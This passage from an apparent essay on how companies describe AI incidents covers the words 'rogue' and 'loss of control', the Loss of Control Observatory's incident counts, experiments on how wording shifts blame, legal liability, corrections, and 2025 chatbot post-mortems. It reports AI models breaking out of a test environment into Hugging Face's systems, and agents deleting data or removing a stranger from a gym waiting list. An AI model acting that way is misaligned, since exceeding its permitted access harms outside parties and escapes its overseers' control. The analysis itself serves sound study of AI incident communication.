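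Booth's headline stated that OpenAI had lost control of a model. That is right by the definition used here, because the models crossed their limits for days and OpenAI did not stop them. But Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI ended the runs once its staff understood what was happening, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from the headline that nobody could stop the models any more. "For several days we did not stop them" would convey the failure without suggesting that it was permanent.

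The blogger Dubach, under the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. A long list of actions can make a model sound unstoppable when nobody had tried to stop it.

Scales can help specialists compare events, but they are poor substitutes for a description. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates the incidents reported by Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as "Level 2" on its scale of loss-of-control risk. Most people have never seen the scale and could not guess whether "Level 2" means a minor fault or an emergency.

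### What the Loss of Control Observatory counts

The same difficulty affects the most widely reported statistic on the subject. In August 2026 the Loss of Control Observatory announced that it had recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The observatory belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, and receives funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

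Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the centre use software to search X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mention an AI system along with signs of deception or alarm, and that include an image or a link to a conversation. One language model discards clearly irrelevant posts, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest out of 9. The researchers keep posts that score at least 5 and merge those about the same event. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this process reduced about 3.4 million posts to 183,420 possible reports, then to 895 credible ones and finally to 698 incidents.

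The paper calls these incidents "scheming-related". Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer or user wants, but the researchers also include behaviour that is only covert or only contrary to instructions. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74 percent) scored exactly 5. The researchers give that score when a post contains clear evidence but it is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. No incident scored 9, and the researchers found no catastrophic ones.

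The incidents vary widely in seriousness. In one, a coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes another, in which an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a morning class. That was unfair to the stranger, but few people who hear that AI is out of control would think of a case like this.

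The scoring is reasonably consistent. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement between two human experts who scored 52 posts was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This agreement does not establish that the posts are genuine, because Claude and the experts looked at the same screenshots, which could be fake. The researchers tell the model to mark down jokes, advertising and probable errors, but accept that some false reports may remain.

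The July total is a count, and people who treat it as a rate will draw the wrong conclusion. A rate would require the number of occasions on which an agent could have misbehaved, which nobody outside the AI companies knows. The count depends on three things:

count = N × r × s.

Here *N* is the number of times people use AI agents, *r* is the share of those uses in which the agent misbehaves, and *s* is the share of the misbehaviour that ends up in the observatory's data. Misbehaviour enters the data only if a user notices it and posts it on X with an image, and the software then picks it up. From June to July the count rose by a factor of 306 / 158, or about 1.94. If use had grown by 25 percent and the share of misbehaviour that got posted had grown by 55 percent, the count would have risen by a factor of 1.25 × 1.55 ≈ 1.94 with no change in how often agents misbehave.

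Those percentages are invented, but it is plausible that *s* rose. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July was front-page news, and users who had just read about it may have been more willing to post their own stories. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) cites the observatory's warning that its figures depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to discuss problems in public.

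Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to check whether more talk about AI explained the increase in incidents in their earlier data. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first, while posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold. More talk about AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. The researchers acknowledge that the increase could still reflect more use of agents, or users posting better evidence.

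The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) gives the July figure under that headline, but July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day was slightly lower than an earlier one. The paper had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or 10.0 a day. The record seems to refer to a different period. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a brief that its publisher labels as AI-generated, gives an average of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August.

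The observatory's work is still useful because it finds kinds of misbehaviour that news-based catalogues miss. The true number of incidents could be much higher, since most users never post and companies' internal tests do not appear on X. Other counts differ widely because they cover different things. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July, some of them for older events. In September, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quoted an Axios headline about leading companies investigating "tens of thousands of security incidents". Anyone citing one of these numbers should say in the same sentence what it counts. The observatory's July figure, for example, could be given as "306 incidents identified from users' posts on X, most of which caused no significant harm".

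### Telling a neutral term from a soft one

There are good reasons to prefer neutral terms while the facts are still unclear. A company that announces a "hack" may have to withdraw the word if the cause turns out to be its own faulty software, while "incident" would still be correct. Engineers may also have professional reasons for avoiding a popular word. Dale Klein, a former head of the US nuclear regulator who chaired a panel overseeing TEPCO's safety reforms, said that American regulators typically do not use "meltdown" either. He thought TEPCO's leaders had been concentrating on making the reactors safe and "not necessarily a choice of words" (The Japan Times, 2016).

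Klein's first point is weaker because TEPCO apparently did not consider the term too vague to use. Its manual defined the term numerically, and its vice president had been using it in public. Klein's second point is hard to reconcile with the president's instruction to avoid a particular word, which suggests the wording was deliberate.

No term is perfectly neutral, so writers can't remove every good or bad association from their wording. Hauser and Schwarz (2023), in *Semantic prosody*, review evidence that some ordinary words pick up such associations from the words they usually appear with. People were more likely to assume that "endocrination", an invented medical outcome, was bad if it was described as "caused" rather than "produced".

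A more practical test is whether the term leaves out a fact the organisation already knows. On Monday, the pharmacy knows only that orders are missing, so "some orders are missing" leaves out nothing. By Tuesday, its engineers have established that the ordering agent deleted them. "A data issue" is now a euphemism because it leaves out the deletion, even though the phrase is no milder than it would have been on Monday.

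TEPCO's wording fails this test from 14 March 2011 onward, when the company had an estimate far above its own threshold. Muto's earlier phrase, "possibility of meltdown", passes because it conveyed both the danger and the uncertainty, and the company would not have had to retract it if the fuel had turned out to be intact. Hugging Face's "security incident" of 16 July 2026 also passes, because the company did not know whose models were responsible and stated plainly that an AI agent had broken in. OpenAI used the same two words in its headline five days later, when it knew whose models were responsible. The text below the headline included this fact, so the headline misled mainly people who read no further.

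For dramatic terms, the reverse test is whether they add a fact that nobody has established. "Rogue" adds one if investigators have not yet found out what the system's instructions were. "Loss of control" also adds one if the audience is likely to hear it as permanent and the notice doesn't say how long it lasted.

A press officer who has not spoken to the engineers could call Tuesday's deletion "a data issue" in good faith, but customers and neighbours cannot know which department held the information and will reasonably treat the company as one speaker. TEPCO said that its staff had overlooked the manual, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that following it would have let the company confirm a meltdown within three days. The press officer therefore has to ask the engineers what they have found, and check any definition the company has already written down, before choosing a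 word.

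## Who is blamed when a statement says the model acted on its own?

People who read that an AI system acted on its own tend to blame the system more. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they also blame the company behind it less. The phrase can be accurate if nobody told the system what to attack or which steps to take, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that no human decision made the attack possible.

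### One accident, two descriptions

The best-known experiments on wording and blame do not involve AI. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a story in which a Mrs Smith accidentally starts a restaurant fire. In one version, "she flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle", then toppled the candle and ignited the tablecloth. In the other, "her napkin flopped on the centerpiece candle", the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Both versions mention Mrs Smith and use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. The students rated how much she was to blame and decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay for.

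In a second experiment, 179 students also learned that an independent panel had rated her blame as low, medium or high. The panel's rating greatly affected how much they charged her, but the wording still added about $150.

The third experiment used an event that nearly all 589 participants had heard of. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. People read either that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Some also watched a video of the moment, before or after reading. The wording mattered about as much for those who watched the video as for those who only read the text.

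| Judgement | "She toppled the candle" wording | "The candle toppled" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Smith's blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| What she should pay | $935 | $689 |
| What she should pay, given a panel's rating | $731 | $578 |
| Timberlake's share of the blame | 39 percent | 30 percent |
| Timberlake's fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

Part of this may be sensible inference, a possibility Fausey and Boroditsky also raise. Writers normally choose "she toppled the candle" when they think she was at fault, so readers can take the wording as a hint that she was. This explanation is less complete for people who watched the video, since they could judge for themselves what Timberlake had done.

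The effect has replicated fairly well in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant experiments with a large sample of Americans and got the original results. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, also found it among American undergraduates. But when Tonković and colleagues ran the experiments in Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the amount to be paid. Posavec's Croatian follow-up, *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, found an effect on blame for only some accidents and no effect on the penalty for any. A company that publishes in several languages shouldn't assume the same sentence structure will have the same effect in each.

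Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 76 percent of cases with the phrase "broke it" and 70 percent of those with "it broke". The wording may have influenced the court, or witnesses may have said "broke it" when the defendant had clearly done it. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* gives some support to the second explanation, because people who thought they had watched a deliberate act were more likely to describe it with phrasing like "broke it".

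These results apply only partly to AI incidents. "The orders disappeared" has the same structure as "the candle toppled", so it may well reduce blame. "Access was obtained" is a passive, which Fausey and Boroditsky treat as a separate matter and did not test. "The agent deleted the orders" names a culprit, but the restaurant experiments can't show how readers respond when that culprit is a machine instead of a person.

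### Calling an AI an agent or a tool

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested something closer to this. They started from a portrait that Christie's had sold for $432,500 in 2018 and advertised as the work of an algorithm. A Paris collective had selected, printed and sold it, apparently using code put online by a 19-year-old programmer, who received nothing.

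The researchers wrote a story about a similar artwork. Half the participants read about a human artist using AI as a tool, and the other half read about an AI artist that acted on its own. The work then either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaching copyright. When the story presented the AI as an agent, people assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had written the learning algorithm, and less to the artist. Their division of the award or the fine shifted in the same direction, so the wording moved responsibility from one person to another without clearing everyone.

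The pharmacy is in the artist's position because it uses a system that somebody else built. Saying "the agent decided to delete the orders" might shift some of the blame from the pharmacy to the supplier. OpenAI could not have shifted blame this way in July 2026 because it had both built the models and run the test, so any blame that moved from the tester to the developer would have stayed with OpenAI.

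Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their "agent" version both used more human-sounding language and described more independent behaviour, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. The experiment was also about art, so its findings may not apply to a break-in.

### Does the company get less blame?

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied blame for companies directly, using scenarios based on real AI failures. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines or one that censored important news. Some read a version in which the AI had a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film. They blamed the AI more than the others did (3.03 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale), but they did not blame the company less. Their average blame rating for the company was slightly higher, though the difference could be due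 to chance.

In another experiment, 101 people divided 100 percent of the responsibility after an AI showed violent videos to a small child. Giving the AI a personality raised its share from 5.8 to 10.2 percent, and the company's share fell from 29.5 to 23.2 percent. The fall only just passed a one-sided statistical test. The format also contributed to it, since any extra blame for the AI had to be taken from others. Joo advises caution for this reason, and notes that the AI always received less blame than the humans.

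It is plausible, but not well established, that a company can use its AI as a scapegoat. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this fear and the need for more controlled research on the effects of human-like descriptions of AI. Courts and journalists sometimes divide blame as if there were a fixed amount of it, and in those cases Joo's second result may be the better guide.

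Blame also depends on what the AI actually did, however a statement describes it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. People therefore blame a user less when the AI chooses the method. But they blamed humans more than AIs for the same choice, giving a rating of 94 to a person who decided to hack banks after receiving the same vague instruction from an AI.

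A technical explanation can also shift blame. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI had chosen to hack, this split lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. A notice that lists many components may similarly reduce the blame placed on the people in charge, even if its writers only want to be precise.

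Other results conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites one driving experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Differences in the situations and scales probably explain some of the disagreement. Quoting any single percentage as the amount of blame people assign to AI would be a mistake.

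### When the machine cannot pay

Nguyen and colleagues asked what happens to an AI's share of the blame once people learn that it can't legally be at fault. They gave 199 American mock jurors two cases each in which generative AI had contributed to harm. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. After learning that an AI system is not a legal person, they divided the fault again among the other three.

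Of the people included in the analysis, 36 percent blamed the AI in at least one case. One juror gave 65 percent of the fault to a system because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and thought the company deserved no separate blame.

Three jurors happened to begin with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, the first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company, which went up to 55. The second kept everyone else's shares in proportion, using in effect

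new share = 100 × old share / (100 − AI's share),

which gives about 12, 47 and 41. The third chose 25, 30 and 45. This juror blamed the company less than before and more than doubled the victim's share, although the facts of the case had not changed.

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault (73 percent), jurors moved at least part of it to the victim, the user or both. If jurors who merely kept the proportions do not count, the figure drops to 26 of 95 (27 percent). Some of those shifts may be noise, because people rarely give identical numbers twice and no comparison group answered again with the AI still on the list. The risk still matters in practice, because in many American states a victim's share of the fault reduces their compensation, and in some it can rule out compensation altogether.

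Nguyen and colleagues found that jurors who thought of the AI systems they used in daily life as more human-like were hardly more likely to blame the AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epstein and Joo, who changed the description of the AI in the story. A company's description of its own model could still affect whom people blame.

### The dispute over "rogue" models

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026, the word "rogue" was common in descriptions of the incident. It appears in the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press report, but not in OpenAI's written statement.

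Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, thought this account shifted the blame from the company to its model. "They're not saying, hey, we messed up with our experiment," he told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He added that AI companies benefit from making their products sound like science fiction. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the announcement mainly public relations and only secondarily an admission of fault. He thought the real story was that OpenAI had weakened the models' guardrails, tested them in a poorly sealed environment and monitored them too loosely to stop them.

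OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that investors take the company's stories about dangerous models to mean that its models are powerful.

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), Willison dismissed claims that the incident was a stunt, pointing out that Hugging Face would have had to be part of the conspiracy. He also noted that ExploitGym researchers had published evidence of such abilities in May, when the best model they tested built working attacks for 157 of the benchmark's 898 flaws. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* adds that OpenAI's chief executive said the company had paused training after the incident, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. The blogger promises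 to retract this argument if the pause turns out to have had another cause.

Willison is right that the attack was real, and later investigations leave no serious doubt. But a company can advertise a real event, so this doesn't answer Klingebiel or Hutchins, who accepted that the attack had happened and objected to how OpenAI presented it. Willison himself wrote that OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrails.

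The criticism of OpenAI's wording is partly fair. In the passages that Willison quotes, the models do nearly everything. They "identified and chained vulnerabilities" and went "to extreme lengths". OpenAI wrote that they ran "with reduced cyber refusals" without saying who had reduced them. Elsewhere, though, OpenAI wrote that "we" ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. A careful reader could find the human decisions, but the memorable verbs describe what the models did.

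Hutchins's complaint about monitoring looks stronger now than it did in July, because OpenAI has disclosed that on-call staff advised on 27 June against stopping a suspicious run. The word "rogue" fits poorly with that history because it suggests a well-supervised system that suddenly began acting against its owners.

Leaving out that the models acted independently would also mislead people, especially security teams, who usually ask who would want to attack them. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted to attack Hugging Face. The attack happened because models with a narrow goal found a way to achieve it through another company's servers. A team that had read only "OpenAI broke into Hugging Face" might look for a motive and conclude that it was safe because it had no enemies.

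### Putting both facts in one sentence

"On its own" is true of the choice of target and of the individual steps, as far as anyone has established. It is false of the conditions that made the attack possible. OpenAI could have said both on 21 July:

"We switched off some of our models' safeguards to test how well they could attack software. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. As far as we know, nobody chose that target for them or directed their steps, but we did not notice in time to stop them."

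This wording uses no word like "rogue", and it describes what the company itself did. If its writers knew that staff had seen earlier escapes, it would still have been incomplete without a second sentence disclosing them.

Nobody has tested a sentence like this on readers, but one of Carro and Lagnado's experiments gives some reason to expect that it would work. They added a developer who had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants then rated the developer about as much a cause of the theft as the AI that had carried it out. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, while their ratings of the user fell. People seem able to hold both an AI and its developer responsible if they are told what the developer did.

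When a company doesn't yet know what part people played in an incident, its statement can say that it is still checking. On Tuesday, before the pharmacy has traced the permission, it could write, "Our ordering agent deleted the orders, and we are checking what permissions we had given it." "We" is better here than "an employee" because the manager who clicked "allow" may have been following company policy. Writing "an employee" would risk creating what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", her term for the tendency to blame whichever person was closest to the machine.

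### Legal responsibility

A company's lawyers may like the phrase "acted on its own" because computer crimes generally depend on what someone knew or intended. Hutchins said the offence is to hack a website knowingly. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* explains that laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act still apply when software breaks in. But the law doesn't treat a model as having knowledge or intent, so prosecutors would have to show that a person or a company had it.

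*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some lawyers see an extremely high burden for any criminal case, because there is no evidence that the developers designed their models to break into other networks. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, said a company would have to be at least reckless, by which he meant that it was substantially certain the crime would occur and went ahead anyway. Hutchins called OpenAI "reckless" in the everyday sense of the word, which is not a legal finding.

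The defence that nobody could have foreseen an incident gets weaker with each new one. Calo thought it should not be so hard to prove that a company could have anticipated such an attack "now that it's begun to happen". By September, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who doesn't want the animal to hurt anyone but knows that it could, and still puts no lock on the cage.

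His comparison suits civil law better than criminal law. Someone who sues for negligence has to show a lack of reasonable care, not an intent to harm. California has gone further. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announces a law that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still dispute that it could have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else, including the victim, was partly at fault.

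Saying "our model behaved unexpectedly" may hurt a company in court. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI's surprising behaviour as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. A court may never decide this question for the July intrusion. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Hugging Face's chief executive said in the summer that the company would not sue for the time being, and called for a change in US law instead.

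## What happens when an early explanation proves wrong?

An early explanation that proves wrong often keeps shaping how people understand an event, even after they have read and remembered the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. A correction works best when it replaces the false cause with the true one, which a company can't do while it still doesn't know the cause.

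### The warehouse fire

The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the best-known experiments on the effect in 1994. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that the fire had started in a closet where someone had carelessly stored volatile materials. A later correction stated that the closet had been empty.

The participants then answered questions that required inference, such as what might have caused the toxic fumes. The correction had ruled out the easy answer, burning chemicals in the closet, but over 90 percent of the people who had read the correction still mentioned the volatile materials at least once. Forgetting doesn't explain this. In an earlier version of the experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, about 30 percent of participants kept relying on the retracted cause, and nearly all of them could recall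 the correction.

Researchers usually measure the effect with three groups, a design set out in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*. One group reads the false cause and its correction, another reads the false cause alone, and a third never reads it. If *R* is the average number of times a group refers to the false cause, then

continued influence = R(corrected) − R(never mentioned).

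Suppose that, on average, people who read only the false cause refer to it four times, people who also read the correction refer to it twice, and people who never read the false cause mention it 0.5 times. The correction has removed two references but left a continued influence of 1.5, the difference between two and 0.5. Corrections usually reduce the influence of a false cause without eliminating it.

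There are two main explanations for why people keep relying on a false cause after it has been corrected. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes one, in which the false cause and its correction compete in memory and sometimes only the false cause comes to mind. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* sets out the other, in which people build a mental model of the event and a bare denial removes the cause without replacing it. On this view, readers would rather keep a story they know is partly false than accept one with a gap in it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* reports recent evidence for an explanation of the second kind.

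A gap in the story would also explain why offering a replacement cause helps. When Johnson and Seifert gave some participants evidence of arson, the closet no longer influenced their answers. Later researchers have rarely removed the influence completely, but two meta-analyses, by Chan and colleagues (2017) and by Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), support including an alternative cause in the correction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that the influence remaining after a correction was small on average, so the 90 percent figure, which counts anyone who mentioned the materials even once, makes the effect look larger than it is. They also found that corrections worked better when they came from whoever had made the false claim, which is a reason for a company to correct its own mistakes before journalists do.

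An early explanation can still affect whom people blame after it has been corrected. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a scenario in which a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish, and a news report accuses a company of dumping toxic chemicals. The report later states that there is no evidence against the company. Readers still tended to agree that the company should take responsibility.

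The findings apply better to some kinds of claim than to others. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence on whether a retracted accusation, such as an affair with a friend's wife, continues to affect people's opinion of a man. In an experiment by Hamby and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, a retracted claim about citrus drinks had less influence when the patient in the story failed to recover. The researchers suggest that people try harder to understand bad outcomes correctly. However, the warehouse fire was also a bad outcome, and the retracted explanation clearly continued to influence people, so a bad outcome may not be enough to make corrections work after an AI incident.

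### When there is no true cause to offer

Suppose the pharmacy blames hackers on Monday evening, before its engineers have read the logs. On Tuesday morning it withdraws the claim and says only that the investigation continues. Customers now have no explanation for their missing orders. People are most likely to keep believing a retracted explanation when nothing replaces it, so some customers will still think a criminal has their medical records.

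The pharmacy can replace the wrong explanation with a correct one even if the new one is incomplete. Later on Tuesday, its engineers know that the ordering agent deleted the orders, but not why. The pharmacy can tell customers, "Hackers did not delete the orders. Our own ordering agent did, and we are still finding out why." The Swedish broadcaster TV4 did something similar when it blamed human error and a failed backup for its deleted series.

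If the company doesn't even know which system was responsible, it could list the explanations it has ruled out and those it is still checking. No experiment seems to have tested whether such a list works as well as a single replacement explanation. The list might also leave people remembering several false causes.

Another possibility is to call the first explanation provisional so that people might give it up more easily. Nobody seems to have tested this directly either. The nearest evidence comes from Rich and Zaragoza's *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2015), which compared stated and implied causes. In one crime story, readers who had only seen hints that a son was guilty relied on that idea more after the correction than readers who had seen it stated, according to Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*.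 A second experiment gave the same result, even though its correction pointed to evidence against someone else. Rich and Zaragoza suspect that people who work out a cause for themselves build a richer story around it.

Later experiments with three other scenarios found no such difference, so hints may not be worse than plain statements, but there is no sign that they are safer. A company that writes "we are examining unusual traffic from abroad" should expect many readers to conclude that foreigners attacked it, and may not be able to correct that belief later.

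Warnings have had mixed success. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that Ecker and colleagues told people in advance that false information can persist after a correction, and the effect still appeared. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that forewarning reduced reliance on a retracted claim when the correction came from a highly credible source. The word "preliminary" is a much weaker warning than either of these. It is still worth using when accurate, because readers need it to judge the claim, but it doesn't make publishing a guess safe.

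### Confident and cautious announcements

A wrong explanation also reduces trust in the speaker, probably more if the speaker sounded certain. In November 2020, before most people had heard how well the real COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022).

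Some participants read a confident announcement that the vaccine was "60% effective", that there was "a very good chance" it would work for them, and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. Others read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that some things about the vaccine might still be unknown. Everyone then read that, a week later, the most reliable research put its effectiveness closer to 40 percent.

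The two groups trusted the representative equally before the bad news. Trust then fell in both, but it fell further among people who had read the confident announcement, and ended up d = 0.34 lower than in the cautious group. With a gap that size, a random person from the cautious group would trust the representative more than a random person from the confident group about 59 percent of the time. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in the confident group, although the final gap between the groups could be due to chance.

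The cautious announcement was also wrong, because 40 percent was below its range. Admitting uncertainty may therefore help even when the estimate misses. But the cautious speaker had also made a smaller mistake, because the new figure was only 10 points below the bottom of the cautious range and 20 points below the confident estimate. Batteux and colleagues changed several things at once, including the range, the reason for it and words such as "hopefully", so they cannot say which change protected trust. The week's delay was also imaginary, and in real life some people would have forgotten the first announcement by then.

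The experiment also does not show that caution makes a mistaken belief easier to correct. After the bad news, people in the cautious group thought the vaccine was more effective than people in the confident group did. Caution may have preserved belief in the original message as well as trust in the speaker, and preserving that belief helps only if the message was roughly right.

Most of the earlier studies that Batteux and colleagues cite had similar results. People who learned that a terrorist attack had happened found intelligence forecasters more credible, and blamed them less, if the forecast had expressed uncertainty. Financial forecasters who had ignored uncertainty lost trust when their predictions failed, though investors did not withdraw their money. A study of geological forecasts found no difference. All of these speakers were estimating numbers or chances. A company that names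 the wrong cause can't point to a margin of error afterwards, so it has more reason to wait before naming one.

### Three explanations from 2025

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had to explain a fault in a chatbot during 2025. They differed in how soon they named a cause and in how much their accounts changed.

| Fault | First cause named | First wording | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users | Four days after the full release of the update | "We focused too much on short-term feedback" | After three more days, several changes in combination, and a decision to release despite testers' doubts |
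| xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" | The next day | An "unauthorized modification" | Nothing about who had made it |
| Anthropic's Claude gave worse answers | By 30 August, more than three weeks after the first bug | "A rollout of our inference stack" | Two separate bugs on 9 September, three in all by 17 September |

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and gave one main cause without qualification. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was more detailed and less certain. It offered an "early assessment" that several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped weaken the main signal that kept flattery in check.

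User feedback remained part of the explanation, so the first account was more incomplete than wrong. The larger addition was that some expert testers had felt the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because its automated tests and trial users' ratings looked good. The company now called that decision "the wrong call". Whoever made it must have known about the testers' doubts by 29 April, so an unfinished technical investigation doesn't explain why the first post left them out.

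Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin". Two days later he was "delighted" with the second and compared it to a good post-mortem of an outage. He is only one commentator, and an unusually technical one, but he clearly preferred the second post, though it was less certain, because it contained more information.

xAI was quicker. For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Late the next day, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's standing instructions and announced that it had completed "a thorough investigation", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that someone had got around its review process. The company did not name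 the person.

The technical part of this explanation was plausible, and outside computer scientists had already suspected a change to the instructions. But outsiders could not check whether the change was "unauthorized" without knowing who had made it and who was entitled to approve it. They had some reason to ask, because in February xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for an instruction that briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

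xAI also promised to publish Grok's instructions, and The Decoder (2025) reports that it did. That lets outsiders look for the same kind of tampering in future. When Grok then questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, however, xAI did not immediately clarify whether the change of 14 May was to blame.

Anthropic's account took longest and changed most often. In late August the company said that an update to its inference stack, the software that runs its models, had lowered the quality of Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours (notice quoted by Willison, 30 August). On 9 September its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two unrelated bugs in other models. On 12 September the company added another affected model and, ten minutes later, announced that engineers had found the root causes. Its post-mortem of 17 September, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), described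 three overlapping bugs.

The notice of 9 September looks too reassuring in hindsight. It said that one bug had affected a "small percentage" of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, but the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The notice also called the bug resolved, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

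An early explanation also misled Anthropic's own engineers. In December 2024 they added a workaround for a fault that occasionally made a model skip a piece of text it should have chosen. They removed the workaround on 26 August 2025 because they mistakenly believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and its removal exposed a deeper bug. Naming the wrong cause can therefore lead to the wrong repair as well as misinform the public.

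Willison welcomed the detail, although he thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit". InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who praised the write-up and a programmer who criticised the apparent lack of basic automated tests. The programmer could make that criticism only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

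In April 2026 Anthropic traced another six weeks of complaints to three changes in its products. One was a deliberate reduction in how much reasoning Claude Code requested by default. Anthropic's own tests had shown that this made answers slightly worse but much faster, and the company explained the new setting to users when it introduced it. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". This is true of the models themselves, but anyone who concluded from it that no deliberate decision had lowered quality was wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the reception was mixed and that some people doubted the company's stated motive.

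### Dated corrections and silent edits

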